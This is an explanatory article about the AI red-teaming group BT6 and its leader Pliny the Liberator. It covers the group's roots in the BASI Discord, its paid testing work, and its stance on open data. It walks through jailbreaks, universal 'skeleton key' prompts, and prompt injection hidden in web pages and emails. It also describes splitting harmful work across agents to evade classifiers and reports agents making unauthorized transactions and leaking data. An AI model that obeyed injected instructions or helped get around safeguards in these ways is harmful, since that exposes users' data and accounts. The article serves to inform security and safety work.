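# BT6: Pliny the Liberator's AI red-teaming group

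## How BT6 grew out of the BASI community

BT6 is a small group of hackers who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its leader, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, is known for breaking through the restrictions on new AI models, often within hours of their release. The group grew out of BASI, a much larger community on the chat platform Discord that anyone can join. BT6 vets its 27 or 28 members, whom it calls operators, and takes paid testing work. Almost everything public about the group comes from its own people, mainly through its website, *Hunters of Unknown Unknowns*, and Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), the first major podcast interview with Pliny and a colleague called John V.

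### Guardrails and the ways around them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. Developers do not want a model to help with everything it can, so they train it to refuse some requests, add filters, and give it standing instructions (the "system prompt") that the user normally does not see. These measures are called guardrails. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an article from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes guardrails as brittle and lists racist propaganda and leaked personal information among the things they should prevent.

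Suppose a supermarket puts a recipe assistant on its website and instructs it to talk only about food. A customer asks for a limerick about football, and the assistant declines. The restriction that makes it decline is called a guardrail. If the customer then finds a wording that gets the assistant to write the limerick anyway, that wording is a jailbreak. The term is older than chatbots; iPhone owners used it for getting around Apple's locks on their own phones.

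The supermarket might respond with a classifier, a separate model that checks each message or reply and blocks the ones it judges to be out of bounds. The classifier will make mistakes. It may let through a football limerick disguised as a question about half-time snacks, or block a parent who wants to bake a football-shaped cake. Sophos' *Three-headed dogs and long tails* explains that real filters have the same problem with higher stakes. People can disguise harmful requests as role-play or academic work, while innocent requests can be very close to a dangerous topic.

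In a prompt injection, the customer does nothing wrong. For example, someone publishes a soup recipe with a hidden instruction for any AI that reads the page to recommend a certain brand of olive oil. The customer's assistant fetches the recipe, follows the instruction, and recommends the oil. The attack is more serious when the assistant can read email or spend money.

Red-teaming is when the supermarket asks somebody to try all of this before the launch and report back. A red-teamer can use the same techniques as a prankster, but has the owner's interest in mind. Contests are one way to organize red-teaming. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has helped run one, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such competitions as a unique way to assess how AI systems hold up under attack. Pliny became famous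 by posting jailbreaks on social media for everyone to copy, which is harder to classify as either red-teaming or a prank.

### Pliny the Liberator

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny, then using the name Pliny the Prompter, posted a jailbreak for it on X. Anyone could paste the text into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray image, both of which the model would otherwise have refused. VentureBeat (2024), which reported these times, interviewed Pliny afterwards by direct message and also reported earlier jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

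BT6 now describes its leader as infamous for breaking "every frontier model within hours of release". The GPT-4o case fits that description. The claim about every model is the group's own, though a host on the podcast credited Pliny with jailbreaking GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, in about a day.

Accounts differ on how long these jailbreaks last. VentureBeat wrote that the GPT-4o prompt worked until OpenAI patched it. In the same article, Pliny claimed that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. When people reported that a prompt had stopped working, Pliny said, a few retries or a couple of changed words would bring it back. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI blocked one wording but left the underlying weakness in place.

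Pliny specializes in universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request and sometimes across many models. On the podcast, Pliny calls them "skeleton keys." Many of these prompts are in a public collection named Libertas, Latin for liberty. Pliny believes that AI companies train their models against the collection and that, as a side effect, a decorative string of characters that serves as Pliny's signature has turned up in unrelated WhatsApp messages. This account is hard for outsiders to check.

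The motive Pliny gave VentureBeat was partly temperament ("I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something") and partly a belief that people should have free access to information, that users should know what models can really do, and that guardrails are largely fruitless. The last claim is too strong. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, a researcher who also attacks models for a living reports that defenses improve where companies put effort and money into them, and that robustness varies a lot between providers. But the talk also partly supports Pliny, because the speaker's team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, and the speaker thinks the problem is a long way from solved.

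AI companies seem to have tolerated this. Pliny told VentureBeat that they had received several warnings but had never been banned by any provider, and that the companies that got in touch had been "quite impressed". The blog post *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours* notes that TIME magazine later put Pliny on its 2025 list of the hundred most influential people in AI, and that Pliny had no background in software engineering. By then, Pliny's X account had more than 100,000 followers.

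### BASI

The Discord server began as BASI PROMPT1NG. VentureBeat dates its launch to May 2023, which is hard to reconcile with what Pliny says in the same article. Pliny said they had started jailbreaking about nine months before the interview, which means August 2023 at the earliest. Pliny also recalled that the first members, "a handful of Twitter friends", challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs, the personalized versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI first let users build in November 2023. Perhaps the server opened in May and stayed nearly empty until the autumn, but that is a guess, and only the year can be stated with confidence.

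Sources also differ on who founded it. VentureBeat credits Pliny, as does a list of jailbreaking communities by Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The written notes to Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* credit John V, whom the other two sources don't mention, as a co-founder of the server, spelled "Bossy" in the notes. He may have been among the early Twitter friends, in which case the disagreement is mostly about what counts as founding.

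In 2024, Pliny described the server's aims as teaching people about prompts and jailbreaking, advancing red-teaming, and eventually gathering the people who would bring about "Benevolent ASI", which is presumably where the server's name comes from. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The early members made up red-teaming games for each other. VentureBeat's reporter also found a channel for adult material, and images of a pop star drinking that members had made by bypassing an image generator's guardrails.

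On the podcast, John V put BASI's membership at nearly 40,000. Discord's server directory, *Discover Your Next Favorite Server*, later showed 53,359 members, about 6,000 of them online, though Discord warns that such figures are approximate. That made BASI bigger than the official server of the French AI company Mistral, which had 36,961 members. BASI has material for beginners, and Pliny says that people who learned jailbreaking there come back to say thank you. The community also holds competitions with small giveaways and enters into small partnerships with outside organizations. Pliny's single rule for these partnerships is that everything they produce has to be open source.

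Some readers may have commercial reasons for being there. John V claimed that several AI security start-ups from the past two or three years "actively scrape that server", copying members' posts to build guardrails and other products. He named no company and offered no evidence, but the claim is plausible. Pillar Security puts BASI first on its list of places where new jailbreaks appear. The same article says that Pillar trains its detection software on real-world attack data and that its researchers look for new techniques in the wild. It does not say that Pillar takes data from BASI, and the company's researchers could read the server without scraping it.

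### From the server to the strike team

No source gives a founding date for BT6, but the group existed by mid-November 2025. Its first public appearance seems to be the Latent Space podcast episode released on December 16, 2025, in which the interviewers remark that BT6 had been "kinda stealth until now". The interview took place about a month earlier, since one of the hosts mentions that Anthropic had "yesterday" reported an attack in which hackers used its Claude model to orchestrate much of the work, and Anthropic published that report on November 13. BT6 was probably not brand new by then, because the podcast's notes mention operators in two cohorts, which suggests at least two rounds of recruitment.

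The paid work goes back further. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that they lived on contract work, "including some red teaming". John V had come to the field through prompt engineering and research on fooling machine-learning systems. He said on the podcast that he and Pliny met because the circles were small, began to share research, took on some contracts together and became friends. BT6 looks like an extension of that arrangement to a couple of dozen other people. This is an inference, because on the podcast Pliny and John V discuss the server and the group side by side but never quite say that one produced the other. Only *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, a little-known blog, states outright that BASI grew into BT6, and it is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that Pliny and John V speak for both.

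A closed group could do work that the server could not. A company that wants somebody to attack an unreleased product cannot give it to 40,000 strangers, especially if John V is right about who is copying down what they write. It needs a few people whose names or records it can check and who can sign a contract. Neither Pliny nor John V gave this as the reason for founding BT6, but the group's website is aimed at such customers: AI labs, businesses and governments "who can't afford to be surprised".

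On its website, BT6 explains its name with a story about Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius during the eruption of AD 79, to observe it and to rescue his friends, while others fled. The group says that it too moves towards risk. Pliny the Liberator had told VentureBeat almost the same story in 2024, including the motto "Fortune favors the bold", to explain their own pseudonym. They added that the admiral died in the attempt, which the website leaves out. The story does not account for the letters or the number in "BT6", and the group does not spell out the initials. The site also calls BT6 "the SEAL Team 6 of the latent space", after the US Navy's best-known commando unit. Latent space is the internal mathematical space in which a model represents what it has learned. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security specialist and BT6 operator, repeats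 the comparison on his own website.

| | BASI | BT6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Anyone with a Discord account | People vetted for skill and integrity |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 in late 2025, according to John V; 53,359 in a later listing by Discord | 27 operators according to BT6, 28 according to Latent Space |
| Purpose | Learning, sharing and competing at jailbreaking and red-teaming | Testing AI systems for clients, and research among the members |
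| Paid work | Small giveaways and partnerships | Selective engagements with AI labs, businesses and governments |
| Publishing | Everything from a partnership must be open | Asks for open data, but accepts secrecy if a contract requires it |

The last row shows the largest change. BASI's rule on partnerships has no exceptions, at least as Pliny states it, while John V says BT6 is "open source up until we can't be". BT6 kept much else from BASI. John V describes it less as a business than as a smaller, better version of the server. He says members swap notes, test each other's ideas and branch out into robotics or blockchains, and that the conversation "alone is payment enough". He compared Pliny to King Arthur and the operators to the knights of the round table.

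Both groups also draw on Pliny's reputation. His public jailbreaks attracted people to BASI, and that record is the first thing BT6 presents to clients. It is less clear whether people move from BASI to BT6. When the podcast's hosts asked whom their listeners should follow, John V pointed them to the BASI server and the operators' social media accounts, but did not say how a newcomer on the server might become an operator.

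## Who belongs to BT6 and how members are chosen

The two people who speak publicly for BT6 are hard to identify. Pliny uses a pseudonym, John V gives no full surname, and Latent Space altered both of their voices for the podcast. Several of the operators are much easier to identify because they run security companies, speak at conferences and publish under their own names.

### Leaders and vetting

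BT6's website, titled *Frontier AI Red Team* in March 2026, names only Pliny. Latent Space's notes present Pliny and John V as the group's joint leaders. Philip Dursey, who runs a company called Hypergame, may also be senior in the group. His company's website, *Mirror Matrix*, gives him a second title, "MD, BT6", where MD presumably stands for managing director.

Nobody has explained how the three divide the decisions. John V compared Pliny to King Arthur and counted himself among the knights, which would give Pliny the final decision. But he was paying a compliment, and may not have meant to describe how BT6 works.

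According to the podcast's notes, BT6 had 28 operators in two cohorts in December 2025, "vetted on skill and integrity". That phrase is the only public information about how the group chooses its members. The group has not said who does the vetting, whether candidates take a test, or whether anyone can apply.

Skill is probably easier to check than integrity. Somebody who posts working jailbreaks on the BASI server has already shown thousands of people what they can do, which would make the server a natural place to recruit. But if an operator testing an unreleased model finds a prompt that gets it to give dangerous advice about chemicals, the client has to trust the operator not to sell the prompt or post it on X. Some employers use criminal record checks or security clearances to decide whom to trust. BT6 may do the same, but it has not said so.

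By March 2026 the group was advertising 27 "active operators", one fewer than in December. One person may have left, or only one of the two counts may include Pliny. BT6 publishes no list of members that would explain the difference.

It is also unclear whether BT6 is a registered company. Its website gives an email address but no company name. Dursey's title sounds like a business title, and somebody has to sign the contracts, but the signer could be an individual operator or a company that one of the operators owns.

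### John V

Pliny told the podcast's hosts that they had "started out just prompting and shitposting". John V started by reading research on fooling machine-learning systems, a field called adversarial machine learning, including Nicholas Carlini's work and studies of computer vision. For example, changing a photo of a cat too slightly for a person to notice might make a program label it a toaster. Jailbreaking applies a similar idea to words instead of pixels.

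John V briefly mentioned contracts that he and Pliny took on together before BT6 was public, but he did not name the clients or say what the work involved. His mention is the only known source for these contracts.

John V did much of the talking about the group. When a host asked about consulting, John V offered to answer and began by calling Pliny the "poster boy" for AI hackers worldwide. He also told listeners which operators to follow.

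### The operators John V named

Four of the people on John V's list are identifiable in an automatic transcript of the Latent Space episode. The transcript renders Philip Dursey as "Philip Derzy" and Ads Dawson as "Eds Dawson", and it makes other names unrecognizable.

Dursey is the only one of the four who clearly calls himself a member. His company builds simulated environments for testing AI agents and offers clients BT6's people as live opponents. He describes himself as a former chief information security officer with about 20 years' experience. His book *Red Teaming AI* (2026), which a bookseller scheduled for July, is a manual for attacking AI systems. He recommends tracing how an attacker could move between a system's components, its data and the people who use it, instead of working through a checklist. For example, a bank might test its chatbot thoroughly but overlook the supplier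 whose data trained it.

Jason Haddix is the chief executive of Arcanum, a security testing and training company. According to a speaker biography from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, his 20-year career included running security at the games company Ubisoft. In July 2026, according to the *Archive* of his newsletter, he released version 1.6.1 of the Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy, which he calls "The AI Attacker's Atlas".

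Ads Dawson is a staff researcher at Dreadnode, which works on AI for offensive security. He discussed that job in *Continuous Red Teaming in the AI Era*, an episode of the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks. He is also technical lead of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. *Ads Dawson*, a speaker page from the professional association ISC2, gives his philosophy as "think evil; do good".

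The fourth is Joey Melo. John V said that he used to work for Pangea, an AI security company that CrowdStrike had just bought.

Only John V's word links Haddix, Dawson and Melo to BT6. The career histories in Stackforce's *Jason Haddix* and *Ads Dawson*, both from May 2026, do not list BT6. This is weak evidence against membership, because Stackforce is a recruitment site that compiles such profiles, and people often leave out groups they belong to on the side. John V is also unlikely to have invented well-known colleagues on a podcast that their own industry listens to. But his list dates from late 2025, and any of the three could have left since.

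Unlike Pliny, the named operators have long records in conventional security. Pliny says that writing jailbreaks is "99% intuition", and intuition may be enough to make a chatbot misbehave. But a client whose chatbot can also read customer records needs someone who knows how to test databases and networks, as Haddix and Dawson have done for years.

### Jamieson O'Reilly and Moltbook

Jamieson O'Reilly, who breaks into banks, casinos and government agencies at their request to test their security, also calls himself a member. He founded the security firm Dvuln in 2016 and now runs Aether AI, which builds AI systems that imitate attackers. He says on his website's *About* page that he holds several Australian security clearances, so a government has already vetted him to some extent.

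His best-known recent finding concerns Moltbook, a discussion site whose users are supposed to be AI agents, programs that can act for their owners without asking about every step. In late January 2026 the agents' posts went viral, and some people took them as evidence that AI was escaping human control. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had let AI write all the site's code.

Every agent on Moltbook had a secret key, which worked like a password. The site kept these keys in an online database and gave visitors' browsers a general key to that database. This can be safe if the database limits what each visitor can access, just as residents of an apartment building can share a front-door key because each apartment has its own lock. Moltbook had not set such limits. O'Reilly discovered that anyone could look up an agent's secret key and post whatever they liked in its name.

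The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million exposed keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents.

Wiz also found that a stranger could edit any post on the site. AI agents read those posts, and many of them had access to their owners' accounts. An edited post could have carried a prompt injection to thousands of agents, much like the hidden olive oil instruction in the soup recipe.

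O'Reilly reported the flaw to Schlicht and offered to help fix it. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), he sent instructions, heard nothing for a day, and discovered during the wait that the problem affected the whole system. The news site 404 Media confirmed the flaw by changing O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. The first repair came at 23:29 and the last at 01:00 on February 1. O'Reilly had said two database commands would be enough, but the repair took four rounds because Wiz kept finding more that was exposed. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* also dates O'Reilly's discovery to January 31, which makes a day of silence before the repair unlikely. Perhaps he first wrote to Schlicht a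 day earlier and found the full extent of the problem on the 31st. It is also unclear how much his report contributed to the repair, since the only detailed timeline is Wiz's.

None of this seems to have been BT6's work. Wiz acknowledges O'Reilly in a note but does not mention the group. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, credits only Wiz. O'Reilly does not credit BT6 either, though his website mentions the Moltbook research right after his BT6 membership, so a reader could easily connect the two.

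*AI advances in security, healthcare, and autonomous agents show growing capabilities*, from the news aggregator PulseAugur, relays an X post in which O'Reilly said he was honored to join BT6. The post's number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to April 30, 2026, three months after the Moltbook finding. BT6 was therefore still recruiting after its first two cohorts, and its new member had recently been in the news.

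### The website's totals

BT6 has 27 operators and advertises more than 160 years of combined experience, more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities and more than 30 conference talks. It gives no list to support any of these three totals, which appear to cover the members' whole careers, mostly before they joined.

The 160 years of experience are plausible. They average about six years per operator. Haddix, Dursey and Dawson would account for about 53 of them, leaving the other 24 people to average about four and a half years each. But at most a little over half of the total can be experience with modern chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even if all 27 operators had started attacking it that day, they would have had about 90 years between them by March 2026.

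Experience can also be counted in different ways. Stackforce calculates just under ten years for Dawson, while he claims more than thirteen in his summary on the same page. The longer figure seems to start from 2013, when he was an apprentice on an IT service desk.

The 4,000 vulnerabilities average about 148 per operator. That is a lot for most people, but some hackers make a living from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Haddix once topped the rankings at Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programs. He says a team he led there assessed more than 22,000 vulnerabilities in 2018 and 2019, so BT6's total must leave out that kind of work. BT6 has not said what it counts as a vulnerability, so a jailbreak that works on ten models could count as one or ten.

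Thirty talks, on the other hand, is surprisingly few for 27 people. Haddix speaks regularly at the large security conferences and might account for many of them himself. Perhaps BT6 counts only talks about AI. The number of talks would be the easiest of the three totals to prove, since conferences publish their programs and many put recordings online.

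## What BT6 tests and what it advises

The tests BT6 offers clients are broader than Pliny's public jailbreaks. John V told Latent Space that the group looks at the "full stack", meaning the model together with the software, data and accounts that a company connects to it. Each connection, he said, is another target for attackers. Security specialists call these targets, taken together, the attack surface.

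BT6 lists six attack surfaces and six areas of harm on its website. Many entries overlap, and most fit into the groups below.

| What BT6 tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Language interface | A user finds a wording that gets the model to ignore its restrictions or reveal its system prompt. Restrictions that work in English may fail in another language. |
| Images and sound | A picture or recording contains instructions that people don't notice but the model follows. |
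| Agents and their tools | An agent that can use accounts or software obeys a stranger, or passes the stranger's instructions on to other agents. |
| Supply chain | A company builds its product on a model or a collection of documents that somebody has tampered with. |
| Private data | A model reveals personal details from its training data or from files it can read. |
| Dangerous knowledge | A model gives real help to somebody who wants to build a weapon. |

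BT6 also offers to test robots, voice cloning, and whether a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The list is long for a group of 27 people, and BT6 may not have done everything on it.

### A chatbot with email and a browser

Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir uses a chatbot to write announcements. At first the chatbot can only reply to her, and nobody else can reach it. If she jailbreaks it into writing a rude limerick about the tenors, nobody else will see the limerick unless she sends it to them.

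She then lets the chatbot read the choir's email, so anyone who knows the choir's address can send it text. A prankster could email a hidden instruction for the chatbot to tell the secretary that there is no rehearsal on Thursday, and she might believe it. The chatbot also has access to the members' phone numbers, but it can't pass them on.

Once she lets it send email, it does. The prankster can ask for the phone numbers and might get them.

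Giving the chatbot a browser increases the risk, because anyone with a website can now hide an instruction where the chatbot may read it. If the secretary is still logged in to the choir's account at a sheet music shop, the chatbot might also order music the choir doesn't want. The model hasn't changed, but more people can influence it and it can do more for them.

Agents also make such mistakes without a prankster. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and deliberately ambiguous instructions. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and leaked data in 14.1%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

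### Fixing the system before the model

Pliny uses a similar leak to explain the difference between security and safety. Security means making sure an agent that knows your grandmother's card number doesn't give it away. Pliny thinks safety should mean preventing harm in the physical world, and complains that AI companies use the word for training models to refuse requests, which Pliny calls "lobotomization".

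BT6 tries to avoid contracts of that kind, including work on a model's personality. Pliny says that when the group's operators find a vulnerability, they always recommend looking at the system layer, which is everything around the model, before changing the model's training.

In the choir's case, a system-layer fix might be software that lets the chatbot write only to members and requires the secretary to confirm every order. The chatbot could still follow the prankster's instructions, but it couldn't send the phone numbers to an outsider. Alternatively, the developer could train the model to ignore instructions that arrive by email. This would help every customer at once, but it might work only most of the time.

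Some vulnerabilities have nothing to do with the model. Training could not have protected the agents on Moltbook, because the site had left their keys in an open database.

But training can also improve security in Pliny's sense. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker to make them more resistant to prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan then tried 1,810 known attacks on them, and OpenAI estimates that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but an 8.5% chance is still far too high for a model with unrestricted access to a bank account. BT6's order of priorities therefore makes sense for agents, as long as the client doesn't stop after the first step.

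The advice is less useful for dangerous knowledge. If a chatbot without tools explains how to make a weapon, the developer has no permissions to remove. The developer can train the model to refuse, leave the knowledge out of its training data, or add a classifier. A classifier is technically part of the system layer, but Pliny counts it among the guardrails they object to. BT6 nevertheless advertises tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. Neither Pliny nor John V explained on the podcast what they would recommend to a client whose model failed one of these tests.

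John V said he prefers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to "putting bubble wrap on everything".

### Are guardrails security theater?

On the podcast, Pliny called it a waste of time to connect guardrails with safety. One of the hosts then brought up "security theater", measures that look protective but achieve little, and gave airport pat-downs as an example. Pliny argued that experienced attackers quickly switch to another model, that defenders are "fighting against infinity" because the attack surface keeps growing, and that layers of refusals make models less capable and creative. They acknowledged that companies sometimes manage to lock down a particular area.

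Experts have kept finding ways past AI models' safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its researchers later needed six hours to develop one that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With privileged access to GPT-5.6, they often needed only hours, according to OpenAI's account as reported in the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers after months of expert work. Both companies have since added defenses against it.

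Pliny is right that no guardrail has yet kept out every determined expert, but the amount of work a jailbreak takes also matters. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

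This is compatible with Pliny's record of breaking new models within hours. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* explains that a model can do well on the dangerous requests its developer has worked on even if people on X get it to write something toxic soon after its release. Getting a model to write explicit song lyrics is therefore poor evidence of how well it protects knowledge about weapons.

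#### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed measurements of a guardrail come from Anthropic, whose first classifiers of this type Pliny attacked in a public contest in 2025. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what its Claude models may help with, and used it to generate training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that one classifier then checked what users wrote and another checked the answers. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

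| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 4.4%, down from 86% without classifiers | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two results for jailbreaks come from different tests, so they don't show how much better the second generation is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation as a system in which a probe, a detector that uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a more powerful classifier that checks both the question and the answer. The probe is allowed to be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

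The probe builds on interpretability research, so the field John V prefers to guardrails has helped to make one.

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts broke an earlier version with automated tools and a lot of effort. The drop in refusals also looks smaller in their comparison, where the older type of system refused 0.073% of requests. Even so, the measure offers some real protection, because it blocks about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise work.

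#### What refusals cost

A separate classifier doesn't make a model less intelligent, but it uses computing power and sometimes blocks a harmless request. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers much worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the guardrails may therefore get poor advice.

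Pliny's complaint about lost capability applies better to refusal training, but the evidence for it is thin there too. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable models were and how well they resisted attacks. If refusal training seriously reduced capability, the best-defended models should tend to be less capable. This isn't conclusive, because a rich company can afford to work on both. OpenAI's latest models also suggest that refusal training doesn't do serious harm to capability. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

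The downside of refusals is easiest to see in security work, where defenders often need to ask the same questions as attackers. OpenAI admits that its extra checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company gives vetted defenders access with fewer guardrails and has trained a special model that refuses less. It probably wouldn't do this if refusals had no downside, and people like BT6's operators are especially likely to notice it.

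#### Whether attackers switch models

Some attackers do switch to uncensored models. In 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied logs that attackers had left behind when they used AI. One attacker, who was looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, kept getting refusals and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Talos concluded that guardrails had not provided much protection, and that most attackers got past them without sophisticated techniques.

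Talos also found cases where refusals helped. An unskilled user got a model to build a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, but had to keep arguing when the model resisted requests to improve it. Other novices who asked for help breaking into systems were told to prove they had permission. The logs probably understate how well guardrails work, because someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little for Talos to find.

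How easy it is to switch depends on the alternatives. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to estimate an attacker's cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000. AISI had already broken GPT-5.6, but its experts had privileged access and were not limited to FAR.AI's toolkit. OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses between the two tests.

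FAR.AI agrees with Pliny that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It wants companies with weaker defenses to catch up, because every weakness it found has a known defense that other developers already use.

That would not stop anyone from using models with downloadable weights, whose guardrails are easy to remove. In late 2025, AISI estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Pliny's point about switching is therefore strongest for crimes that don't require a very good model, such as writing a convincing scam email, because the attacker loses nothing by switching. Somebody who needs the most capable model may have to wait, and AISI argues that society can use those months to prepare.

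Defenders have also partly answered "infinity" by automating the search for jailbreaks. Automated search won't find them all, but it can find many before an attacker does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the company searched for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Pliny warned that attackers would divide harmful work among AI agents so that each part looked innocent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign of this kind against about 30 organizations. John V recalled on the podcast that Pliny had posted the warning on X in December 2024. The date comes from his memory, but it fits Pliny's account that the idea came from experiments with Claude's ability to operate a computer, which was new at the time.

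*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security company Irregular, points out that the individual requests in the campaign looked like ordinary security work. Only the whole sequence showed what the attackers were doing. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time could miss such a campaign even if it judged each conversation correctly. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, for reasons that go beyond this case. OpenAI has started to give its monitoring systems more context about users it considers high-risk. But Irregular notes that attackers can also spread the work across several AI companies, so that no company sees more than a fragment of it.

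## Work with companies and the demand for open data

BT6 asks companies to let it publish the data from its tests. If the supermarket hired BT6 to attack its recipe assistant, the operators might end up with a file of 5,000 messages, the assistant's replies, and a note of which attacks worked. If they published the file, a rival supermarket could try the same messages on its own assistant and a researcher could look for patterns in them, but a prankster could also use them to get football limericks.

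### The rule and its exception

John V told Latent Space that the group's ethos is "radical transparency and radical open source". He said a company may want BT6 to test something new under a contract that forbids the group to talk about it, then lose interest when BT6 asks to publish the data. If BT6 has to choose between keeping quiet and never touching the new technology, he said, it keeps quiet, which is what he meant by "open source up until we can't be".

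Latent Space's written notes to the podcast describe a stricter position. They sum up the ethos as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested", and credit Pliny and John V with turning down work for large companies. On the recording, John V says nearly the opposite about BT6, and in his example the company walks away. His own words are better evidence than a summary written to advertise the episode. The stricter position does describe BASI, whose partnerships must all be open.

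Pliny argues for open data partly on grounds of fairness, saying that people who contribute attacks for free should at least be able to see what they have collectively produced. Pliny also thinks AI companies have too few researchers to explore their models alone, so everyone would learn faster by sharing.

Pliny does accept that publication "can be on delay" and that a country may keep a dataset from a direct enemy. A delay gives the developer time to fix a weakness before it is made public, but a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's.

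### Anthropic's contest

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its first constitutional classifiers. The contest had eight levels, each with a forbidden question about chemical weapons. Players had to get Claude to answer, and an automated judge decided whether the answer was good enough.

Pliny joined the contest after people on X called on them to try. By Pliny's account, they passed about four levels with a modified version of an old jailbreak. Then the interface stopped showing new questions. Pliny resubmitted their earlier answer, the judge accepted it, and this kept working until the completion message appeared. Pliny explained this on X and posted a screen recording.

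According to Pliny, Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug in the interface, that its servers showed no winner yet, and that everyone was welcome to keep trying. Pliny was back at the first level and, understandably, didn't want to start again. But Anthropic was right not to declare a winner, because Pliny had never faced the last four questions.

Pliny asked what they would gain by continuing, and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". Anthropic offered money instead. The first person to pass all eight levels would get $10,000, and the first to do it with a universal jailbreak would get $20,000. Pliny remembered the bounty as $30,000 or $20,000, probably because of these two prizes. Pliny refused to take part unless Anthropic published the data, and says it never did.

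Others continued after Pliny refused. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000 in total. Pliny's refusal neither stopped Anthropic from learning that its system could be broken nor got the data published.

Pliny and Anthropic also disagreed about what counted as winning. One of the podcast's hosts thought that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had moved the goalposts by asking for a single jailbreak that worked on all eight levels. Pliny wondered what "one jailbreak" means when the questions change and the conversation has several turns.

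The distinction matters for safety, though, because someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to many questions, and finding a new trick for each takes much more work than reusing one. Pliny's complaint about the judge is harder to dismiss. They said it often accepted bad answers and rejected good ones, and compared the contest to playing skee-ball with a broken sensor. If the judge was often wrong, the number of winners is a less reliable measure of how well the classifiers worked.

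Publishing everything would have been dangerous, because the successful conversations contained answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic could still have published the players' messages without Claude's answers, or only the attacks that failed. Either would have been useful to other developers.

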